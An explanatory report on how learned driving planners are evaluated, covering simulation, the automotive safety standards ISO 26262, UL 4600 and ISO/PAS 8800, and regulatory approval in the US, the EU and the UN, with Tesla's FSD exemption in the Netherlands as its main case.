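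A fair comparison would count the same kind of crash on both sides, in cars of similar age, on similar roads and in similar conditions. It would use the 30-second window and include crashes where the car sent no data. Researchers would also need the mileage and the crash descriptions to check the result. The senators asked NHTSA to require companies to disclose mileage, fleet size, road type, crash severity and the method behind any safety claim they make publicly.

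Even a perfect comparison would measure Tesla's software together with the person who must supervise it. To judge the planner alone, engineers have to estimate what would have happened if that person had not stepped in.

### What simulation adds

Simulation is one way to make that estimate. After a human takes over, engineers can rerun the scene without the takeover and see whether the car would have crashed. They can also repeat dangerous scenes thousands of times without putting anyone at risk, and test a new release before it reaches the road. Waymo reports that it has driven tens of billions of miles in simulation and drives millions of real miles each week.

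Simulated miles are not equivalent to real ones, however. Suppose engineers run 100,000 versions of a scene in which a lorry hides an oncoming car, and the planner crashes in 20 of them, or one in 5,000. If they estimate that the scene occurs once in every 2 million miles of real driving, they should expect the planner to crash this way about once in 10 billion miles. But if the scene is ten times more common than they think, so are the crashes. The crash rate within the scene may be wrong too, for example if simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones. More runs would reduce the uncertainty from chance but would correct neither error. They would not reveal crashes in scenes nobody thought to simulate, either.

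Developers therefore have to test the simulator as well as the planner. They can recreate a real event in simulation and check that the same software drives as it did on the road. NVIDIA's two drives along one highway served a similar purpose. Developers can also compare how often hard braking or minor contact occurs in simulation and in traffic, or predict a new release's crash rate and later compare it with the real one. Waymo uses its road results this way to check its process for approving releases. All these tests work best for common events. Simulation would help most with fatal crashes, but there are few real cases to compare it with.

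Waymo says its planner, its simulator and the "Critic" that assesses the driving all derive from one AI model. The company presents this as an advantage, because improving the model improves all three. But if the model is wrong about how cyclists behave, the simulated cyclists could move just as the planner predicts, and the Critic might not flag the error. Waymo warns that without a discerning critic, the driving software could end up "grading its own homework". Real crash data are valuable partly because they do not come from the model.

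Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to measure its rate of fatal crashes, so it has also studied them in simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about the mistakes that kill people now, but every simulation began with a human error, so the test could not reveal fatal mistakes that only software would make.

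## Did safety standards rule out learned planners?

None of the main safety standards for cars bans machine learning by name, and all of them are voluntary. A standard records what an industry agrees is good practice. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) contrasts standards with regulations, which are legally binding. A company can ignore a standard without breaking the law, though its customers or a court may ask why it did so.

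A standard could still keep learned planners out in practice by requiring evidence that nobody can produce for a neural network. ISO 26262, published in 2011, comes closest to doing this.

### How ISO 26262 works

ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, which concerns hazards that arise when part of a car malfunctions. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, describe a process that runs roughly as follows:

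1. Engineers list the hazards, such as a car that fails to yield to a pedestrian at a crossing.
2. They rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The result is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), or a label meaning that ordinary quality control is enough.
3. They write a safety goal for each serious hazard and break it down into requirements for the system, then for its hardware and software.
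4. They write the software and check each stage of the work against the stage before. The higher the level, the more methods the standard recommends.

Failing to yield would probably be rated level D in a driverless car, since nobody inside could brake. At level C, the standard highly recommends that software keep working with reduced functions after an error. At level D, it also highly recommends an independent parallel system.

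Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, reduce ISO 26262's approach to software to the principle that if engineers work with enough rigour, the remaining risk from software failures will be acceptable. The emphasis is on how engineers work rather than on measuring how often the software fails. This suits hand-written code, where a reviewer can find and remove a fault, better than it suits a neural network, which nearly always has some error rate however carefully its developers work.

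Many of the recommended methods also assume that engineers have a complete written specification, that a person can read the code, and that a test suite is better if it runs more of that code.

### Checking the methods one by one

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in the standard. Of these, 34 apply to individual units of software and the rest to the architecture that connects them. The researchers assessed whether engineers could use each of the 34 on a learned component.

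Some of the methods in safety standards work unchanged on a neural network. Engineers can test the network with extreme input values, or break some of its connections to see how the system responds. Other methods need adapting, such as the walk-through, in which colleagues go through the code step by step. About 40% don't apply at all, such as the rule against using the same variable name for two things, because a network has no variable names.

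That example shows why the 40% is a poor measure of lost safety. The rule prevents confusion that can't occur in a network, so omitting it makes the network no less safe. Salay and colleagues blamed the mismatch on the standard's bias towards programming languages such as C, and proposed stating the purpose of each technique instead. Most of the highly recommended techniques that work unchanged belong to the lower integrity levels, which is less encouraging for planners.

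The 2018 report is more informative because it separates the lack of a complete specification from the lack of readable code. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the methods would remain usable given each problem, giving more weight to methods the standard recommends more strongly. "Verification" here means checking the software against its specification, for example by inspection, and "testing" means running it.

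| Problem | Verification methods that survive | Testing methods that survive |
|---|---|---|
| No complete specification, but readable software | 50% | 52% |
| Complete specification, but unreadable software | 26% | 97% |

So if a network has a good specification, most of the inspection can't be done, but almost all of the testing still can. A learned planner can have both problems, and then even fewer of the checks would be possible than either row suggests.

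Salay and colleagues recommended that the standard allow machine learning in individual components but not for a whole driving system. If a single network drives the car, retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange its internal structure, so engineers have no stable parts to assess. This recommendation would allow a learned planner that receives a list of objects from perception. But a requirement that Salay and Czarnecki proposed a year later might rule it out, because engineers would have to write conventional code wherever it could acceptably meet the safety requirement. Both recommendations were academic proposals for changing the standard, not part of it.

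### One requirement in code and in a network

Suppose the safety goal is for the car to yield to a pedestrian at a crossing. An engineer might turn this into a software requirement that the planner must plan to stop if a pedestrian is on the crossing, or will reach it less than 2 seconds after the car would leave it.

A hand-coded planner can enforce a two-second margin at a pedestrian crossing with one comparison. If the car would clear the crossing in 4 seconds and a pedestrian would arrive in 5, the code plans a stop, because 5 is less than 4 + 2. The engineer can test arrival times of 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 seconds, and a coverage tool can confirm that the tests ran both outcomes of the comparison. A reviewer can trace the hazard through the safety goal and the requirement to the line of code and its tests, or trace the line back to the hazard.

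Suppose the developer trains a planner on 50,000 recordings of people driving up to crossings. Engineers can still trace the requirement to those recordings, to a training penalty for entering an occupied crossing, and to a set of test scenes. They can't identify the weights (the adjustable numbers in the network) that make the car yield, or show that other weights never override them. Coverage tools don't help much either, because almost any scene runs almost all of the network's arithmetic. A single test can therefore "cover" the network and reveal little about it. If the planner stops correctly at 5.9 seconds and proceeds correctly at 6.1, it will probably behave sensibly at 6.0, but nothing in the weights guarantees it.

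The trace through the code also has limits. The 5 seconds is a forecast, which in many cars came from a network, and another network classified the object as a pedestrian. The requirement also doesn't cover a person who stands at the kerb looking at a phone and might be about to cross. The engineer can show that the car will plan a stop for anything that the rest of the software labels as a pedestrian and predicts will be on the crossing in time. This is useful, but it falls well short of showing that the car yields to pedestrians.

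### Hazards without a fault

A car can be dangerous even when nothing in it has broken. The network that learned to brake in response to a dashboard light, for example, would drive past a pedestrian while running as trained. Baidu's rules sometimes left the car with no acceptable trajectory, although every rule worked as written.

ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality". According to Salay and Czarnecki, it extends the analysis to foreseeable misuse and to the limits of sensors and algorithms, including learned ones. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger a dangerous response, such as low sun behind a pedestrian, and test the car in them.

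ISO 21448 treats learned and hand-coded planners much more equally than ISO 26262 does. Salay and Czarnecki found that it covered hazard analysis and vehicle tests but set no requirements for developing the software itself, so it had no equivalent of the code-based methods that neural networks fail. But it was still a draft when they wrote, and the full standard wasn't published until 2022. For most of the 2010s, developers had ISO 26262 but not ISO 21448.

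### The safety case and UL 4600

In April 2020 the US standards body Underwriters Laboratories published UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Philip Koopman led its development. To meet the standard, developers must present a safety case rather than follow a list of methods.

Underwriters Laboratories (2020) describes UL 4600 as technology neutral. The standard sets no pass mark and no acceptable level of risk. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, by one of the standard's main contributors, adds that an independent assessor must review the safety case, but the assessor may work for the developer, and the developer need not publish anything. Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, told Mobility Engineering Tech in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that "you can't pick up UL 4600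 and design a vehicle to it".

The standard does provide a long list of topics that the developer must consider. The scope of the third edition, from UL (2023), includes errors and bias in machine learning training data. In one of its examples, a developer decides that its cars won't drive in snow, but snow can fall without a forecast. The safety case must then argue that a car caught in snow can stop safely in its lane, and that this will happen rarely enough for the risk to be acceptable.

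A short safety case for the crossing might begin with the claim that the car yields to pedestrians at crossings reliably enough to be acceptably safe on the streets where it is allowed to drive. The argument then splits this claim into smaller ones that each need evidence.

| Smaller claim | Evidence for a hand-coded planner | Evidence for a learned planner |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement covers the situations the car will meet | Hazard analysis, recordings of real crossings | The same |
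| The planner meets the requirement | Code review, tests of each branch, closed-loop tests | Checks on the training data, closed-loop tests. Gap: no review of the logic that connects one tested scene to the next |
| The latest update hasn't changed this | Review of the edited lines, repeated tests | Repeated tests. Gap: no short list of what changed |
| The whole car yields in real traffic | Simulation, test track, road miles | The same |

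Both gaps concern the inside of the planner. Developers can narrow them with more tests, or they can add a separate hand-written component that rejects any trajectory through an occupied crossing. The safety case would then depend less on the planner and more on that component.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) showed in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* that a safety case can at least be written for a learned driving system. Theirs covers SimLingo, a model that takes camera images and instructions in ordinary language and drives a simulated car. Its top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. They argue that in each of nine situations, such as changing lanes, overtaking and reversing, the model must follow safe instructions and refuse dangerous ones. For example, if a passenger tells the car to reverse while somebody is standing behind it, the model should refuse.

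It is easier to follow the format of a safety case than to support its claim. Yu and colleagues state as context that SimLingo runs in the CARLA simulator with a camera as its sensor. Even complete evidence would therefore support a claim only about simulated roads. They also cite an earlier safety case for the learned prediction component in Baidu's Apollo.

### ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083

In December 2024 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, its guidance specifically for AI in cars. It extends both ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 and applies to any safety-related function, so it covers planners as well as perception. ISO says the uses of AI are too varied, and the technology is changing too fast, for detailed requirements. The guidance focuses on helping developers build a safety argument for each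 project, much as UL 4600 does.

The guidance covers a learned component from its first requirements to its use on the road. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains that engineers should derive the component's safety requirements from several sources, including its function, the range of inputs it will receive and weaknesses that appear in use. They also manage the training data like an engineered part, with its own requirements, design, checks and maintenance. For the crossing, a data requirement might set a minimum number of recordings of wheelchair users, of children, and of people in dark clothes at night. The guidance also covers testing, the reliability of the training tools, and revalidating and reapproving the component after retraining.

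*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a shift of attention from the implementation to the data and tools. It also objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into a target error rate for the AI component. There is no settled way to do that for Level 3 systems, in which a human must take over when prompted.

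Suppose a developer accepts one crash at a crossing per 100 million miles, and its cars meet a pedestrian at a crossing once a mile. If every failure to yield caused a crash, the planner could fail only once in 100 million encounters. By the formula for test mileage, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 300 million encounters without a failure. If a separate checker caught 99% of the failures, the planner could fail once in a million encounters, and about 3 million encounters without a failure would be enough. The planner's target therefore depends on the share of failures the checker catches, and the 99% must hold for the mistakes this particular planner makes.

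ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, followed in April 2025 and covers the whole driving system at Levels 3 and 4. It includes guidance on setting an acceptable level of risk, testing against it, managing changes after release and building a safety case. An annex applies AI safety guidance to automated driving. The specification exempts any system that was already in operation or under development, which includes every driverless service then on the road. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) argues that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient at these levels and that developers should combine UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 to fill the gap.

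These documents make a learned planner somewhat easier to defend. A developer who followed only ISO 26262 had to explain why many of its methods did not apply, and had to invent substitutes. Developers can now point to a recognised process, and assessors will know what evidence to expect. But neither gap in the table has closed, because well-run data collection still doesn't show what the network will do in an untested scene. Guan and colleagues observe that public evidence for end-to-end planners still consists mostly of benchmark results, not safety certificates. Planners that include a language model are even harder to defend. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for them, partly because a large model may respond too slowly to steer in time.

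### What aviation does

Aircraft software developers face a stricter version of the same problem. Their main standard, DO-178C, calls for them to trace requirements to code and tests, and code back to requirements. Code that matches no requirement is itself a problem, which makes a network with millions of weights hard to fit to the standard. The National Academies also report that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally gets involved early in the development of a safety system, whereas the US road safety regulator more often does so near the end. An aircraft maker therefore has to convince someone outside the company of its methods while it can still change them.

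Aviation has nonetheless accepted decision software that nobody wrote rule by rule. ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems, looks up its advice in large tables of numbers. Its developers described how aircraft move and assigned a penalty to each bad outcome, and a computer calculated the best advice for every situation by dynamic programming, which Baidu's planner also uses to choose a path. Engineers can inspect the penalties, the model of aircraft motion and any entry in the tables.

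The tables took up too much memory for a drone version, so researchers trained small neural networks to imitate them. In 2017 a team that included some of the same researchers proved certain properties of these networks, such as that a network would not report "clear of conflict" for any position and speed within a range where another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. In the safety case, a proof like this would cover the situations between tested scenes, and nobody would need to understand the weights.

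Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, tried a similar approach on steering. Their method starts with a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − 1 and x is between 0 and 3, the result must be between −1 and 5. The last layer's range sets limits on the steering command. If every command within those limits is safe, the network will steer safely for every input in the original range.

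They trained four small networks to steer a simulated car at 32 km/h. The car was 2.16 metres wide and the lane 3.5 metres, leaving 67 centimetres on each side, so they calculated that the car could tolerate a steady steering error of about 0.8 degrees. They then paired images taken from the same positions, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun, and treated every blend of the two as a possible input. On one road, a single calculation covered 133 positions in minutes. Testing every combination of ten blend strengths at each position would have taken 10¹³³ tests.

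The calculation identified conditions in which the networks trained only in clear weather failed, without anyone having to drive in them. It also showed that ordinary testing can miss a network's worst case. One network looked safe at the strengths the researchers had captured but performed worst at a strength between them.

This is still far from a proof about a planner. The networks only steered, the largest had about 102,000 neurons, and the researchers left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random. Staying in a lane is also much easier to define than yielding. A learned planner that receives a list of objects should be easier to analyse than one that receives images, because it has far fewer inputs and each one has a meaning. The readable outputs that help engineers debug a modular system could also help them prove things about it.

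Aviation regulators have been moving cautiously in the same direction as ISO. In 2024 the European Union's aviation safety agency published guidance on "learning assurance", which covers the data and the training process as well as the finished network. That year the FAA also published a roadmap that favours starting with lower-risk uses.

### Why perception could be learned

Engineers used neural networks for perception because they had no good alternative, even though perception fails ISO 26262's central assumption, that a component's required behaviour can be completely specified. Salay and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for recognising pedestrians. A definition that mentions two legs and a standing posture leaves out a person in a wheelchair. An upper limit on height is safer, but also admits dogs and litter bins. If the standard had kept networks out of cars, it should have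 kept them out of perception first.

The researchers accepted this and proposed relaxing the demand for a complete specification where nobody could write one, using partial rules and redundancy to limit the risk. For example, engineers can train two networks on different data to detect pedestrians, and treat a disagreement between them as a warning. People can label the pedestrians in images and count how many a network misses. A planner's decisions are harder to grade, since there may be several good ways to drive through the same junction.

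Planning looked different from perception because engineers already had working code for it. Under the rule that Salay and Czarnecki proposed, engineers would have to program anything they could fully specify. They can easily specify "keep this distance from the car ahead", but not "merge without being too timid", or "yield" when that requires judging whether a person means to cross. So the reason for allowing learned perception, that it can't be fully specified, also applies to some of planning, though developers could put off admitting this while their hand-written approximations worked well enough.

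### Did the standards come first?

| Year | Driving systems | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Boss and Junior drive with hand-coded planners | |
| 2011 | | ISO 26262 |
| 2020 | | UL 4600 |
| 2022 | | ISO 21448 as a full standard |
| About 2023 | Tesla drops its "explicit, modular approach" | |
| 2024 | Waymo describes a learned model that helps generate driving plans | ISO/PAS 8800 (December) |
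| 2025 | | ISO/TS 5083 |

The engineers who built Boss and Junior in 2007 could not have been following ISO 26262, which was published in 2011. That standard adapted IEC 61508, an older and more general standard for electronic safety systems, so the habits behind it were already common in engineering. But the two teams were building cars for a race, and in their published accounts they explain their planners by what worked.

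The later changes don't follow the standards closely either. Tesla, Waymo and Aurora had all moved towards learned planning before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared. When Bagnell and Dolgov explained why they wanted separate parts, and Elluswamy explained why Tesla had once used them, they talked about debugging, testing and performance. The closest match to the standards is the NVIDIA team's worry in 2016 about how to verify its network's robustness, since ISO 26262 lists verification methods.

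ISO 26262 therefore mostly formalized what engineers already believed, that people should be able to read and check software that lives depend on. But formalizing this belief made hand-written code easier to justify, while anyone who preferred a network had to build their own argument for it. This was probably harder for suppliers, whose customers could insist on the standard, than for companies running their own taxis.

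## What must regulators be shown before a learned system drives?

Following ISO 26262 is voluntary, but companies must meet legal requirements before a car drives, and these vary by jurisdiction. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and federal regulators act afterwards. In the European Union, an authority must first grant type approval, which confirms that a vehicle or system meets the rules and may be sold.

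### Self-certification and the Tesla Cybercab

American manufacturers must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover features such as brakes, mirrors and crash protection. They declare compliance themselves, and NHTSA can later check that claim, investigate defects and seek a recall. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), no federal safety rule for automated driving is in force. A developer therefore doesn't have to show federal regulators anything about its planner before launch, whether engineers wrote or trained it. States can add their own conditions. California, for example, requires permits to test self-driving cars and to offer them to the public.

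On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with a small number of Cybercabs, which have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla told NHTSA that the cars met all applicable federal standards. NHTSA opened an audit the same day, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. In *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), NHTSA says it will examine the process and technical data behind Tesla's declaration, including how far Tesla relied on its own decisions that some standards don't apply to the Cybercab. Those decisions matter because many of the standards assume a human driver. For instance, a rule about what a driver must see in a mirror is hard to apply to a car that has no driver or mirrors.

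The audit doesn't mean that Tesla broke a rule, and it has little to do with planning. Tesla could satisfy NHTSA on every standard without showing how a Cybercab chooses a gap in oncoming traffic, because no standard covers that. If the planner chose badly, NHTSA could open a defect investigation, but only once the cars were on the road.

A federal standard for planning would be hard to write. The law firm Sidley Austin explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that federal law requires these standards to be specific and objective. Unlike a maximum stopping distance, "merge without being too timid" does not meet that test. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It is taking comments until July 2027 on possible chapters about safety cases, testing methods and driverless launches, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues vehicle regulations.

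Federal law therefore does little to explain why American developers were cautious in the 2010s. No federal rule stopped Waymo or Aurora from using a learned planner. Recalls, lawsuits and state permits were concerns for any developer, whether its planner was learned or hand-coded.

### Why a single network conflicts with UN Regulation 171

In Europe, driver-assistance systems like those Tesla sells normally need approval under UN Regulation 171, which dates from 2024. The regulation limits how sharply the car may corner, for example, and sets conditions for manoeuvres the car starts without a command from the driver.

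In *ADAS L2 developments* (June 2026), Gouweleeuw and Mostert, two officials of RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, gave two reasons why some learned systems may not meet all the regulatory requirements. End-to-end systems sometimes cannot practically be bound by specific limits, and the traditional approach of repeatable tests doesn't suit them well. By "end-to-end" they meant a single large network that turns sensor data into control signals, so their remarks don't automatically apply to a learned planner inside a modular system.

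A bend in the road illustrates the first problem. Tesla treats a sideways acceleration of 3 m/s² as the regulatory threshold. Sideways acceleration is the speed squared divided by the bend's radius, so on a bend with a 50-metre radius the car reaches the threshold at about 44 km/h. An engineer can make a hand-coded planner discard every faster trajectory. A learned network has no line of code that contains the limit, and one trained on people who take the bend at 50 km/h will tend to take it at that speed too, which produces about 3.9 m/s².

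But engineers could limit the network's output with a few lines of code that slow the car before the bend. A rigid limit may sometimes make driving worse, though, for instance if the car needs to swerve around a child. Tesla makes a similar argument in *Article 39*, an online summary of its evidence, objecting that the regulation's restrictions prevent "intuitive and safe actions" that the system has learned.

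The second problem is that a learned system that passes a test may not behave the same way again. An examiner might send a car towards the same dummy pedestrian three times and pass it if it stops each time. A network usually gives the same output for exactly the same input, but no two runs produce exactly the same camera images. Three successful stops are also weak evidence that the car would stop for a pedestrian in different clothes or different light. A hand-coded planner that depends on learned perception raises similar doubts, but the examiner can at least test its planning rule separately.

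### The Article 39 exemption

Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law allows an authority to approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain the conflict, describe the effects on safety and the environment, and present test results proving that the technology is at least as safe as those rules require. If the manufacturer meets all the conditions, the authority must grant approval.

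Tesla applied for its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system, or FSD. It asked for five exemptions, to let the car:

- start manoeuvres itself on highways without asking the driver to hold the wheel, provided a camera can monitor the driver
- do the same on other roads
- start a manoeuvre even when the monitoring has detected inattention or is warning the driver
- corner harder than the regulation allows
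- exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the surrounding traffic

Much of the conflict came from the functions Tesla wanted to offer, though the learned planner made some of the limits harder to satisfy. Tesla blames its neural network, which chooses a trajectory by weighing probabilities and therefore, it argues, doesn't fit "rules-based, deterministic regulations". But all five exemptions concern what the car does, and a hand-coded system that changed lanes by itself while the driver's hands were off the wheel would need the same permission. When RDW announced the Tesla approval, it pointed out that Ford had also used Article 39, for a hands-off motorway system.

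RDW's approval of FSD took effect in the Netherlands on 10 April 2026. It covers Level 2 driver assistance, and RDW stresses that a car using FSD is not self-driving. The driver remains responsible and may let go of the wheel, but must watch the road and be ready to take over immediately. If the driver keeps looking away, the car warns them and eventually disables the system for a time.

### The evidence behind the Dutch approval

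RDW spent more than 18 months on the assessment. In their presentation, Gouweleeuw and Mostert list an audit of the manufacturer's whole organisation, a review of the safety concept, checks on the simulation software, track tests and a driving examination on public roads. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* adds that RDW staff carried out more than 1,000 test runs over more than 3,000 hours, some in extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million km of FSD driving in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system.

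This is much more than an American regulator would see before a launch, but the numbers are small for measuring rare failures. Even if the car had passed all 1,000 runs, the formula used for test mileage would give 95% confidence only that it fails fewer than about 3 in every 1,000 such runs. The 1.8 million km (about 1.1 million miles) is less than the 1.6 million crash-free miles needed to show a crash rate below that of American drivers.

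To get around this, Tesla included more common events in its file. In Europe, automatic emergency braking came on 77% to 97% less often with FSD than in Teslas that people drove themselves. But Tesla describes its European test cars as an engineering fleet, and a professional paid to watch the software may brake before the emergency system activates. Part of the difference may therefore come from comparing professional drivers with ordinary ones.

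The company also ran over 230,000 tests on fixed routes in six European cities, each an encounter with a feature such as a traffic light, crosswalk or roundabout. It reports no safety-critical events and a pass rate above 99%. By the same formula, the rate of critical events would be below about one in 77,000 encounters. If a car meets ten such features per mile, that is at most about one critical event every 7,700 miles. That rate could be acceptable with an attentive driver but would be far too high without one.

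Tesla has data from nearly two billion miles driven with FSD in North America in 2025. It reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, depending on the type of road. It acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. If owners switch FSD off in heavy rain, for example, more of the dangerous miles are counted as manual driving. RDW has also warned that the American and European versions of the software are not comparable.

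Under Article 39, RDW had to compare FSD with the requirements it doesn't meet, so the benchmark was ordinary driver assistance. This is a narrower test than whether the planner is safe. RDW first called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems" and later "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test. Both times it gave the strict monitoring of the driver as the reason. Tesla makes the same point in its file, arguing that judging FSD only on how it performs manoeuvres would misrepresent its safety design. The approval is therefore evidence about a learned planner, a monitoring system and a human working together, and provides very little evidence about whether the planner could drive alone.

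### Criticism in the Netherlands and beyond

On 16 June, the Dutch infrastructure minister explained the approval in the House of Representatives. The day before, Reuters had reported that Tesla gave European regulators misleading safety data, according to the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads. RDW responded that it had not relied on Tesla's word. It said its data experts had checked whether Tesla's data were complete and accurate, and had independently reviewed the statistics.

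Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because RDW keeps manufacturers' commercially sensitive information confidential. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla asked for the safety file to stay sealed. Without evidence that others can inspect, this falls short of full assurance. ETSC complained in its letter to transport ministers that the public had seen no evidence for RDW's claim that correct use of the system improves road safety. It added that independent research had found no benefit from this kind of assistance beyond that of the crash-avoidance technology EU law already requires.

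*Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that experts who examined Tesla's method for Reuters said the company's study gives no evidence that FSD saves lives. This is a serious objection to Tesla's publicity but a weaker one to the approval, since Article 39 requires only equal safety. The secrecy is harder to defend, because an outsider would want to check whether the system meets that standard.

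RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, and it can impose measures if it finds a problem in the data. Tesla must also assess whether each software update affects the exemptions. After the June debate, RDW reported that nearly 40,000 cars had driven about 24 million km (15 million miles) with the approved system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". That is far enough to provide useful evidence about injuries if RDW counts every injury as "relevant". But the count leaves out any crashes that drivers prevented, so it is weak evidence of how FSD would drive without supervision.

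### How other EU countries decided

An Article 39 approval is valid only in the country that grants it until the EU's member states vote to extend it, though other countries may recognise it sooner. *Lithuania and Estonia authorise Tesla FSD with Belgium and Greece fast-tracking* (ETSC, 2026) reports that Lithuania did so first, followed by Estonia. *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* (Prior, 2026) reports that Denmark, Belgium, Slovenia, the Czech Republic, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland and Italy had joined them by late November. With the Netherlands, that makes 12 of the 27 member states.

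EU-wide approval needs support from 15 countries that together have at least 65% of the EU's population. The 12 have less than 30% of it, and Germany would bring the total to just under half, so Tesla needs several more large countries. Germany supports an EU-wide approval but has not recognised the Dutch one. France and Sweden have withheld their support. The responsible committee discussed the system in May without voting, and the vote has since been postponed several times. ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date.

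The main dispute is about speed. The original approval let the car exceed the limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Tesla's evidence for this exemption was that in 98% of high-speed cases the car drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. A system that imitates people can easily learn to speed as they do, but other drivers' behavior is weak evidence that speeding is safe. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved a change that cuts the margin to 10%, or 55 km/h in the same zone. Germany also considered the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading, and Tesla has renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe.

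Governments could have raised both objections against a hand-coded system. The new speed margin also weakens the argument that a network cannot be held to specific limits, because Tesla found a way, whatever the method, to apply a number that governments insisted on.

### The 2026 UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving. They apply from Level 3 upwards, so they don't cover Tesla's supervised system. One version, UN Regulation 185, is binding on countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which recognise one another's approvals. The other, Global Technical Regulation 26, is a template that the United States, China and others may turn into national law. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States won't.

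Both versions require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A manufacturer must provide:

- a safety management system, which is an audited set of company procedures for handling risk from development until the cars leave service
- a safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, with evidence that the simulation is credible
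- monitoring and reporting once the cars are in use, with recorded data for investigators

Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A rule with a pass mark might require a five-second gap for a left turn across traffic. Under the UN rules, the manufacturer must argue that its car chooses gaps as carefully as a competent driver would, and show which situations it tested and why those were enough. The authority can examine that reasoning and ask for more tests.

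Some of the requirements are very broad. Sidley quotes one from the draft template: "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". Mobileye had a similar goal for RSS, but it also supplied formulas for what counts as causing a collision. The UN template contains no numerical performance requirements and doesn't mandate any technology. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed clarification under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the "competent and careful" standard, and no single method would be presumed better.

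This flexibility suits a learned planner, which fits poorly with fixed limits. As a result, Regulation 171 sets more specific limits for a car with a supervising driver than Regulation 185 does for one without. But the driverless car's developer must prove more, because it can't rely on a person to catch the planner's mistakes. The flexibility also means that a great deal depends on the assessor's skill. In October, the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation 185 that the text gives no specific method for assessing.

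### What regulators have still to decide about learned systems

That same month, Japan proposed a three-step review of how the rules should treat single-network systems. It acknowledged that these systems can respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps. But it was concerned that people can't see how a system reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Regulators would first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the text.

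Regulators also haven't settled how to handle updates. A UN paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises assumes that a regulated driving system does not learn while in use. A retrained system is a new version, which the developer must validate again and release through a controlled update. This prevents the planner from changing from day to day, but it doesn't settle how much testing each new version needs. The Netherlands has suggested auditing how a company manages its training data, model development and changes, so that authorities wouldn't have to approve every updated model again. That would make frequent retraining practical, but it would mean relying on a well-run process to catch a bad release. A competent team can miss one for a while, as NVIDIA did with PilotNet, whose simulator scores rose as its driving became less stable.

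China's representative told the UN working group that its national standard builds on the UN template and adds more specific provisions. The standard, published in July 2026, applies to new types of Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles from July 2027. For example, if the driver of a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. If a severe fault makes that unsafe, it should at least stop in its lane. A learned planner could meet these requirements, but a developer may find it easier to write a separate fallback by hand and test that instead.

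### Does regulation now favour one design?

No major regulator formally requires a hand-coded planner. Under American federal rules, developers don't have to show anything about planning in advance, so they have no legal reason to prefer either a hand-coded planner or a learned one. Regulation 171 does favour systems with firm limits. Tesla won approval despite this, but only after 18 months of assessment in one country, and it still lacks approval in more than half of the EU's member states. Some of that delay came from the functions and speeds Tesla wanted approved rather than from its neural network.

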